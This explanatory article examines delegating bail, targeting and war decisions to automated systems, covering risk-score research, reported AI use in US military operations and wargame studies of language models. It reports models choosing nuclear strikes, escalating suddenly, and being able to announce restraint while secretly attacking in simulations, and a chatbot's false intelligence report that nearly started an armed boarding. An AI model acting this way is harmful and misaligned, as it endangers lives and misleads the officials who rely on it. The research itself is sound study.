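# Delegating Foreign Policy and Economic Decisions to Automated Systems, and the Limits Set by Human Autonomy

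## What does it mean to delegate a public decision to a machine?

To delegate a public decision to a machine is to let a computer system make a decision that binds people in the name of the state. Governments already do this in small matters. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, mention red-light cameras that issue tickets without a traffic officer, and machine-learning systems that look for fraud and tax evasion in place of government agents. In more serious matters, the machine's output is usually only advice. For years, American judges have received computer-generated risk scores when deciding whether an accused person waits for trial in jail or at home and, in some states, when sentencing.

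Decisions about diplomacy, war, monetary policy and economic planning are very different from decisions about bail. Whether delegation could extend to them is partly a question of how well machines would perform and partly a question of freedom. John Stuart Mill, Alexis de Tocqueville, Friedrich Hayek and Robert Dahl disagreed about a great deal, but all thought that a free society depends on people directing their own lives and keeping some control over those who govern them.

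An automated system is any computer procedure, from a fixed formula to an AI model, that produces a recommendation or a decision. Delegating a decision means giving another person, body or machine the power to make it, rather than asking for advice. When a system supplies predictions, options or recommendations and a person formally decides, the usual term is decision support.

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their own life by their own judgement, and the exercise of that capacity. Self-government is the joint control that members of a political community have over the decisions that bind them. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions, which is separate from the quality of those decisions. An analyst who predicts better than any judge which defendants will abscond still has no right to jail anyone. Engineers use "autonomous" in an unrelated sense. The "autonomous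 computers" discussed in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021) are machines that generate their own solutions free from direct human control. A machine can be autonomous in this sense without having a life of its own to direct, and calling it autonomous does not settle how it affects people's autonomy.

### The parts of a bail decision

Shortly after an arrest, a judge or court commissioner decides whether the accused person goes free until trial and on what conditions. This decision has five parts. First, somebody has to set the aim of bail, which might be to bring people back to court, to prevent new crimes, or both, and weigh it against the harm of jailing a person who would have caused no trouble. Second, somebody has to predict what this defendant will do if released. Third, somebody has to choose what to do about that prediction and issue an order. Fourth, jail staff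 carry out the order. Fifth, somebody has to answer for the result, by giving reasons, facing an appeal, or losing office.

People often confuse predicting with choosing. A model's output is a probability, such as a 35% chance of a new arrest, but that number doesn't determine whether the risk is high enough to jail someone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, treats the cut-off as a normative matter. A court that lowers the cut-off releases fewer people who will do harm but jails more who would have done none.

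An algorithm can take over these parts to different degrees.

At the lowest level of delegation, a machine gives information to the person who decides. American courts use a scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, at bail hearings. It turns nine facts about a defendant's age and record into scores for the risk of missing court, new criminal activity and new violent crime. The judge does the rest of the predicting and makes the decision.

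At the next level, the algorithm recommends a decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula combines the three PSA scores with other information, including the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. This recommendation is a provisional choice, and it depends on the county's tolerance for risk, which somebody had to write into the formula before any hearing took place.

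At the third level, the algorithm decides, but a human can veto its decision. A court computer might issue a release order for every defendant below a certain score unless a judge stopped it within a few hours. The judge's job is then to notice the exceptions, though whether people in that position do notice them is an empirical question.

At the fourth level, the algorithm predicts, chooses and starts carrying out the decision on its own, much as the red-light camera does. People still set the goal and must answer for the result, since a program cannot resign or pay damages.

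The levels are points on a scale because, as Sparks and Jayaram note, people can have more or less oversight of an automated process and more or less power to reverse it. Moving up the scale also changes how the aim must be set. A statute can require a judge to protect the public and leave the rest to the judge's good sense, but a model that chooses needs an objective function, a formula that specifies which outcomes count as better and by how much. American law already has a similar but looser requirement for Congress, which must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency when it delegates power to it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests adapting this rule to AI systems.

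### Loomis and the limits of a score

The best-known legal test of the lowest level is a sentencing case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed that he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge received a report containing scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a person with a group of people who have similar histories and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out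 probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision for the two offenses.

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so he could not test whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described a group, although the law entitled him to an individualized sentence, and that it took gender into account. The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen his scores and could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record. But it ruled that a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also receive written warnings that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's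 population, that some studies have raised doubts about its treatment of minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. Justice Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, added that a judge who considers a score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. The United States Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

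The ruling formally keeps COMPAS at the level of information, but its conditions may have little effect in practice. The trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and no outsider can verify this. Checking the inputs also does not test the tool itself. Loomis could have shown that his twelve recorded arrests should have been eleven, but he had no way to show that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

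### The choice of values inside a risk score

The warning about minority offenders arose from a dispute that had begun only weeks before the court ruled. The news organisation ProPublica had analysed COMPAS scores for some 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin summarised the analysis as finding that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low-risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because "fair" can mean two things here, and the two conflict as a matter of simple arithmetic.

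In a hypothetical example, a tool labels everyone in two groups of 100 people each as high or low risk. In group A, 40 people will reoffend, and in group B, 30 will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Reoffending rate among "high" labels | 60% | 60% |
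| Reoffending rate among "low" labels | 20% | 20% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly labelled low | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The labels are calibrated, which means that each one implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups. A judge can assume that a defendant from either group who is labeled "high risk" has a 60% chance of reoffending. But people in group A who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be labeled "high risk" as their counterparts in group B.

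Suppose a redesigned tool made errors at group A's rates in both groups. It would label about 46 people in group B high risk, and about 23 of them would reoffend. That is roughly 49%, compared with 60% of those labeled high risk in group A, so a judge who treated the label the same way in both groups would be too harsh on group B.

Unless a tool never errs, it cannot have both equal error rates and equally meaningful labels for groups that reoffend at different rates. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *t* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high, and *f* is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high, then the ratio of reoffenders to others among people labeled high is *pt* / ((1 − *p*)*f*). Two groups with the same *t* and *f* can therefore have the same ratio only if they also have the same *p*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the same result from the literature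 that the COMPAS controversy prompted.

More data or a better model can shrink the gap by making the tool more accurate, but somebody still has to decide whether it matters more that a label means the same thing for each group or that harmless people in each group run the same risk of jail. A more basic objection is that *p* itself is suspect. Courts observe arrests and convictions, and where police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, the recorded rates can differ more than the conduct does.

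### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the most influential evidence that an algorithm might outperform judges. The researchers trained a model on a large set of cases heard in New York City from 2008 to 2013, using only information that the judges had at the hearing. The model is a sequence of many decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it.

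Comparing the algorithm with the judges was hard because when a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. It is risky to infer this from released defendants who look similar in the data, because the judge may have jailed this one for something the data do not contain, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases at random to judges who differ in leniency. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the records show how people behaved when lenient judges released them but strict ones would have jailed them. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team ran simulations under a range of assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

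They estimated that release decisions based on the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The main measure of crime was failure to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk people arrested for something minor tended to go free. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than only the riskiest.

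A later analysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan supports the same conclusion more cautiously. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes an estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Rambachan found a clear gain from substituting an algorithm where those mistakes occur. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whether replacing every decision was also a gain depended on how one weighs jailing against misconduct.

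### What happened in working courts

The New York figures come from simulations in which an algorithm decides alone. Courts have mostly tried giving judges a score or recommendation they may ignore, and the results have been much weaker.

Dane County ran the first randomised field trial of the PSA. Court commissioners saw the PSA in half of initial hearings but not in the other half, and they did not have to follow it (Dane County Community Justice Council, *2024 Year in Review*). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Decisions made without the tool differed from its recommendation about 30% of the time, compared with about 25% for decisions made with it. The recommendations therefore influenced some decisions, but they did not make decisions significantly more accurate. The final report, *Abbreviated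 Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues), also describes modest shifts towards the recommendations, with no corresponding change in new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

When Travis County, Texas, abruptly introduced risk assessment, releases without a money bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that neither change lasted more than two months. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) summarises research finding that judges in New York City do not follow the recommendations of the city's assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the whole literature that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

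Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that in Dane County, the PSA's recommendations, applied without any judge, would have done worse than the judges did, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. The data therefore don't support the view that judges there waste good advice. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judges. The New York study tested a more elaborate model on different judges, so both findings can be right. Together they rule out any general claim that machines decide better than judges, or the reverse, and we can infer little about one level of delegation from a result at another.

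### Why bail was open to automation

Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release a defendant, and each decision depends on a concrete prediction. Bail has attracted so much research for these reasons, not because of its importance. Four features of the decision matter most, and they differ in monetary policy and in war.

| Feature | Bail | Setting an interest rate | Going to war |
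|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | Millions a year | A few meetings a year at each central bank | Few in a country's history, each unlike the last |
| One outcome, observed soon | Return to court or new arrest, often within months | Inflation and employment, over a year or more, with many other causes at work | Lives, territory and security, in dispute for decades |
| Stable setting | Fairly stable: the link between record and risk shifts slowly | Less stable: firms, households and markets adjust to the policy itself | Unstable: an opponent studies the decision-maker and adapts |
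| An individual who can appeal | The defendant | Nobody in particular, since the effects fall on everyone | Nobody, and no appeal reverses a death |

When there are many similar cases, a model has data to learn from and its critics can count its errors. A single outcome that arrives early lets officials correct the model. Stability matters because code keeps applying its existing rule when conditions change. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* uses the card game patience as an illustration. Someone playing with real cards can depart from the rules to try something out, but the computer version doesn't allow it. Human judges have some of this freedom when a case arises that a law's drafters did not foresee. Appeals partly make up for a machine's lack of it, since they let a person correct a bad result and may expose a fault that affects many other cases.

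Bail decisions only partly meet these conditions. Jailed defendants never get the chance to abscond, so the evidence doesn't show what they would have done if released, and a new arrest depends on the police as well as on the defendant. Sentencing meets the conditions less well, because judges also consider retribution and deterrence, and no later event shows whether a punishment was deserved. Interest-rate decisions meet them even less well, although central banks have decades of figures from many countries. There is so little data on decisions about war that researchers have turned to simulated crises.

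## How far do automated systems already shape foreign policy?

Governments already give machine output to the people who decide whether to start a war, and they let software act by itself in a few kinds of defence. No public evidence shows that any government has let a machine make the decision to start a war. Most known cases belong to the two lowest levels of delegation, where a machine informs or recommends and a person decides. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials or from politicians with a stake, so some cases are much better supported than others.

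### Two routes into the decision to use force

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways existing AI could enter a state's decision to use force. One is automated self-defence, in which a system selects a response and carries it out. Examples are software that automatically answers a cyber attack, and underwater or aerial drones whose reactions to each other escalate into a fight that nobody ordered. This is the fourth level of delegation, or the third if an officer has time to stop the response.

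A government can delegate the decision to go to war to an automated system without meaning to. Many warships carry close-range guns that, once the crew has switched them to automatic, detect and shoot at incoming missiles on their own, because a missile can arrive within seconds. Shooting at a missile is hardly a decision to go to war, but an automatic response comes closer to one the further it reaches. For example, blocking hostile traffic on a network is routine, but if a system disabled a server in another country, that country might consider it an attack.

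The other route is decision support, which leaves people to decide whether to fight. Erskine and Miller say that AI already contributes indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence, and that more direct contributions are "imminent and inevitable". "Inevitable" is a strong word, since they infer it from how useful the technology is and how hard states compete over it. Still, their article came out in January 2026, and within the year journalists had reported several cases that fit the description.

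### Grok and the capture of Maduro

On 1 October 2026, TIME reported on a previously undisclosed Oval Office meeting in December 2025 between President Trump and Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) cites an official who was there as saying that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, which they did in January 2026. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* gives the official's account of the answer, which was that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall.

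There is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation, as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* also points out. The operation had other possible causes. American forces had been attacking Venezuelan boats, and tensions included a maritime blockade and the designation of Maduro's government as a terrorist organisation. Officials were also planning for a transition in case Trump decided to remove Maduro, according to Dnes.bg's *След тайна среща с Мъск*, a Bulgarian news report. We can't tell from one anonymous witness's account of a meeting whether Trump already favoured the operation and wanted reassurance, or whether he would have dropped the idea if Grok had predicted mass resistance.

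If the account is accurate, this was delegation at the lowest level, since Grok supplied a forecast and the president decided. The forecast seems to have been at least partly right. IBTimes UK cites a report of large celebrations across Venezuela, although members of Congress who later wrote to Trump mentioned only celebrations by exiles in the United States. But the researchers who studied bail in New York could count a model's errors over many cases, whereas this is a single prediction, and Maduro's unpopularity was well known. The forecast also covered only whether crowds would celebrate, which reveals little about who will govern the country a year later or whether the operation was lawful.

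### The letter to the White House

In a letter dated 28 October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked Trump whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They also argued that any official prompts and answers belong to the United States under the Presidential Records Act of 1978.

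Raskin and Garcia object that Trump consulted a chatbot but not Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. This complaint has little to do with AI, since a president who attacked on the advice of his generals alone would also have bypassed Congress. Their other objections do depend on the technology. They warn that unsecured chatbots could expose secret plans and that whoever controls a chatbot can tilt its advice. As an example of the second risk, they cite Grok, which praised Hitler in July 2025 after Musk had changed it to stop it giving "politically correct" answers.

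They requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the topics include whether the White House keeps records of chatbot conversations, whether vendors can read those conversations or train models on them, and what stops staff from entering classified information.

A White House official told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law" (quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*). This statement neither confirms nor denies that the conversation with Grok took place, and it doesn't specify which records the White House thinks the law requires. In April, Senate Democrats had warned that a new White House policy could let officials unlawfully destroy important records (Bruggeman and Charalambous, 2026, *Senate Democrats press White House over loosened record-keeping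 policy*). By August, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026) were defending the Presidential Records Act in court against what they called an administration effort to have it declared unconstitutional. Trump has said little, and when reporters asked him in September what he uses AI for, he replied, "I don't wanna tell you that" (The New Republic's *Trump Refuses to Say What Exactly He's Using AI For*).

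No news report from after the deadline seems to show whether the White House gave or refused the briefing. On 11 November, the White House released a letter warning Garcia against "abusive" subpoenas, but Yeni Şafak's *White House counsel warns incoming Oversight chair Garcia over ‘abusive’ subpoenas* describes a dispute over his coming investigations in general, not over Grok. Garcia and Raskin said the warning would not deter them, according to The Tribune's *Give me a break*. They had made their request as members of the minority party, which cannot compel an answer. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats gain the power to subpoena when they take control of Congress on 3 January 2027.

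A subpoena will help only if someone kept the records. Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who challenged his risk score, could at least see the score and check the answers used to calculate it, but the public cannot check what Trump asked Grok or what else Grok's answer contained.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven is a military system that people use routinely to find targets. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The software company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System, which uses data from many kinds of sensors.

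First, a model trained on labelled images scans pictures from satellites and drones, marks whatever resembles, say, a missile launcher, and gives each match a confidence score. The software then places these detections on a map with other information, such as radar tracks and intelligence reports. An analyst who thinks a detection is a military target nominates it. The software sends the nomination to the people who must check and approve it, and can suggest which available weapon to use. A commander then decides whether to strike.

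Detection belongs to the lowest level of delegation. Ranking targets or suggesting a weapon belongs to the second, because the output is a proposed choice. The system would reach the third level if strikes went ahead unless somebody objected. Early mistakes can go uncorrected all the way to a strike. A model can confuse a water tank with a fuel tank, and a database can still list a building under its former use. The confidence score measures only how well an image matches a category, so a high score doesn't make a strike lawful or wise.

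There is little reliable public information about AI in the Iran war. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said in March that AI was helping its forces process huge amounts of data, according to Dnes.bg. The same report cites an American official who told TIME that the military used Grok to help deploy forces and strike targets. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Maduro, though its role remains unclear. These accounts support the general claim that AI helped with American operations, but they do not establish how many targets Maven proposed in Iran, how often people rejected them, or how long anyone spent checking them.

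Choosing a target in a war is also different from choosing to start one. Erskine and Miller separate the battlefield from the "war-room" for this reason, and Maven belongs mainly to the battlefield. But the two overlap, because a strike on the wrong place can widen a war or start another.

### Allegations of serious error

Raskin and Garcia cite two episodes as proof that AI is already causing disasters or near-disasters in foreign policy. Both are serious, but no official public finding has established what the AI did in either one. The Korea Times notes that neither episode establishes any role for Grok.

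On 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Yeni Şafak's *House Democrats demand Trump preserve AI chatbot records* puts the dead at about 175, most of them girls aged 12 or younger, while House Democrats Raskin and Garcia say that at least 123 children died. Raskin and Garcia quote a Bloomberg investigation that attributed the American strike partly to the military's "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology". That is an allegation about the cause, and "overreliance" could describe several failures. Software might have proposed the school as a target, failed to flag it as a school, or worked as designed while staff skipped a check. Better software might prevent the first two failures but not the third.

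CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes the other episode. An intelligence report that circulated in the spring claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises what four anonymous sources told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

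The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out which chatbot the analyst had used or what the ship was carrying, so the only evidence that the chatbot was wrong is what the sources said. If they are right, the second use of AI did as much harm as the first. Readers would have had reason to doubt a chatbot's guess, but the standard format made it look like the work of trained analysts.

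A system can be dangerous even at the lowest level of delegation. In the ship case, the machine only supplied information and people made every decision, yet one source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war".

### How advice steers a decision

A leader with a hundred thousand intelligence reports and half an hour to spare will read a page or two. Whoever prepares those pages selects the facts, lists the options and forecasts the results of each. If a machine does this work, it can change the decision even though no one has given it the power to decide.

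Suppose a commander has to decide whether to board a suspicious ship. Let *p* be the probability that the cargo is dangerous, *B* the benefit of stopping a dangerous cargo, and *C* the harm of boarding an innocent ship. Boarding is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If the harm is three times the benefit, the commander should board only when *p* exceeds 75%. The commander sets this threshold by weighing benefit against harm, but a machine supplies the estimate of *p*. If its report raises the estimate from 20% to 90%, the decision reverses even though the threshold hasn't changed.

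An automated system can also shape a decision through the options it lists, and it can have more influence when the question is more open. A system asked for ways to remove a foreign leader will probably not suggest leaving him in office. In the Grok case, according to TIME's source, Trump chose the option himself and asked only for a forecast of how people would react.

Automated advice doesn't always have much effect. In Dane County, Wisconsin, seeing an algorithm's recommendation only slightly changed how often court officials departed from it. But those officials had the defendant and the case file in front of them. A commander who cannot see into a ship's hold may have no other evidence to check a high-confidence report against. Advice probably has the most influence when the recipient has no other way to judge the facts, which is common in foreign policy.

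Human advisers also leave things out, and some have interests of their own, but a single system's omissions and biases may spread more widely than any one adviser's. Several federal departments, including the Treasury, already use Grok to varying degrees, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, and the armed forces buy from the same small group of AI companies. Two departments that reach the same conclusion might seem to confirm each other when they have only consulted the same model. Erskine and Miller add that people mistake fluent text for the product of reasoned judgement, which would strengthen automation bias, the existing tendency to defer to computers.

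### The case for machine advice

Decisions about war depend on estimates of threats, an adversary's likely actions and the consequences of each option. Erskine and Miller accept that machine learning looks like an obvious asset here, because it can quickly search huge quantities of data and find patterns that people would miss. They cite reports that contractors working with American special forces have already tested such systems for predicting attacks. Boredom also doesn't affect software, so a program would still mark a truck that an analyst might miss in the tenth hour of watching drone footage.

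The Pentagon's main argument for adopting AI is speed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI. Ynet reports that the strategy stems partly from officials' fear of falling behind China. Faster analysis does not have to make decisions hastier, because if software detects a military build-up two days earlier, a government has two more days for diplomacy.

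Whether this happens depends on what people do with the time saved. In the ship case, AI made the report faster to write, but nobody seems to have checked it until the operation was under way. Intelligence experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* say American agencies have no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce. The chatbot reportedly got the cargo wrong even though it drew on a wide range of sources, as advocates of such tools recommend.

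Human analysts also make grave mistakes. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that the country had stocks of chemical and biological weapons. A fair test would compare how often people make such errors with and without AI on the same kind of task. News reports can't provide that comparison, because journalists seldom cover an accurate report on a ship's cargo.

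## How do AI models behave when they make a state's choices in a simulated crisis?

AI models' behaviour depends heavily on how researchers set up the crisis. In published tests, the rate at which language models choose to use nuclear weapons ranges from zero to 100%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 alone has had rates near both extremes. Researchers can run a simulated crisis hundreds of times and change one detail to measure how it affects the models' choices.

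### How a simulation works

Researchers give the model a written scenario that describes which state it leads or advises and what has happened so far. The model chooses from a list of actions, which might range from opening talks to launching missiles. In a game with several turns, software works out the result of everyone's moves and adds it to the next prompt. Researchers assign points to each action and add them up to get an escalation score.

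Many later tests build on a wargame that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reused the game and describes it in detail. Eight invented nations, each with its own history and aims, interacted over 14 simulated days that began with peace, an invasion or a cyber attack. One model played all eight nations in each run, and Rivera's team compared five models: GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. Nations chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 points for a step such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike.

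All five models escalated early on, none reduced tensions over the 14 days, and all tended to build up arms. The escalation was sometimes sudden and in rare cases nuclear, and the team found no pattern that would have predicted it. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training rewards the kinds they prefer.

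In this scoring system, a nation would need 30 peace moves to offset one nuclear strike, so a few extreme runs can dominate an average.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

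On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could announce restraint and still attack. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each action a value on a scale that the models could not see. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

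In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's two cases to the accident mechanism, which pushed already extreme choices to the top of the scale. However, some of his footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice.

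No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

Deadlines seemed to make the largest difference. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost to its rivals every time and rarely used nuclear weapons. In games with one, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons every time. In one game about the survival of a regime, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned them into all-out war. But Payne's scenarios differed in their stakes as well as their deadlines, so, as he acknowledges, the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

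The rules also favoured aggression. Every game had a winner, and a side that gave ground moved closer to losing. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, but one slowly lost territory. A real government might be content with that outcome, but in the game it counted as a defeat. Some prompts told the model that its opportunity "may not come again", and Claude cited this line as a reason to press its attack.

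### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models with single questions about real countries instead of long games between invented ones. Two international relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The others cover whether to join an arms control agreement, how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build a bomb. The team produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country in charge and adding sentences that raise the pressure. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which gave 380,560 responses. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

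In the escalation scenarios, models could do nothing forceful, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of responses, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of responses with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

A model that was cautious about escalation was not always cooperative on other questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini chose to avoid escalation more often than any other model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often. The models nearly all agreed only on whether to build a bomb, with at least 99% of each model's responses against it.

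The models' choices varied widely with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect states' doctrines rather than bias, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The pattern also varies between tests. In a broader 2025 foreign policy benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

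Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

The models' answers also varied between runs of the same prompt. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model made a nuclear choice in some runs and a non-nuclear choice in others. Even a fairly consistent model could produce the first figure, because one that gives its most common answer about 85% of the time would give it in all five runs only about 43% of the time. Consistency varied widely between models, from full agreement on 72% of prompts for Gemini to 25% for DeepSeek, which was also one of the two most escalatory models.

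### When only the language changes

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, kept the crisis the same and varied the language of the prompt. Two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model reads a fixed history of nine rounds and chooses Alpha's final move on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Launching destroys Beta and wins the game at once, and Beta cannot retaliate. The prompt states that Alpha's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

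Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and situation. When Alpha was far ahead and would have won anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing badly, the language made little difference, and the model launched in at least 90% of runs in all four.

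Models were not consistently more careful in other languages than in English. With Alpha far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and 100% of French and Portuguese runs. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

A follow-up test on Claude Sonnet, again with Alpha far ahead, suggests that the language the model writes its reasoning in matters more than the language of the question. Touchent kept the prompt in English and added an instruction to do all the analysis in a specified language. The launch rate was 93% with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. The instruction to reason in English has nothing to do with strategy, yet it more than doubled the original rate of 40%.

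Touchent's explanation is that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus on victims and survivors, and that a model trained on them picks up those associations. The Japanese answers did often mention moral costs that the prompt left out. In the English runs with Alpha ahead, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of 13 answers that used moral vocabulary, compared with 11 of 17 that did not. Because the model produced its reasons and its decision together, this correlation does not show whether the moral words changed the choice.

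### Evidence of restraint

Other studies have found much less aggression. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models a choice between negotiating, matching an opponent's move and escalating. In the territorial disputes, negotiation gained half a point of territory for certain, matching had a 50% chance of gaining one point, and escalation had a 25% chance of gaining two. All three therefore had an expected value of half a point. In over 700 valid decisions across three English-language scenarios, the models escalated once. When Payne translated one of these scenarios into French, the models escalated in 12 of 245 decisions, or about 5%.

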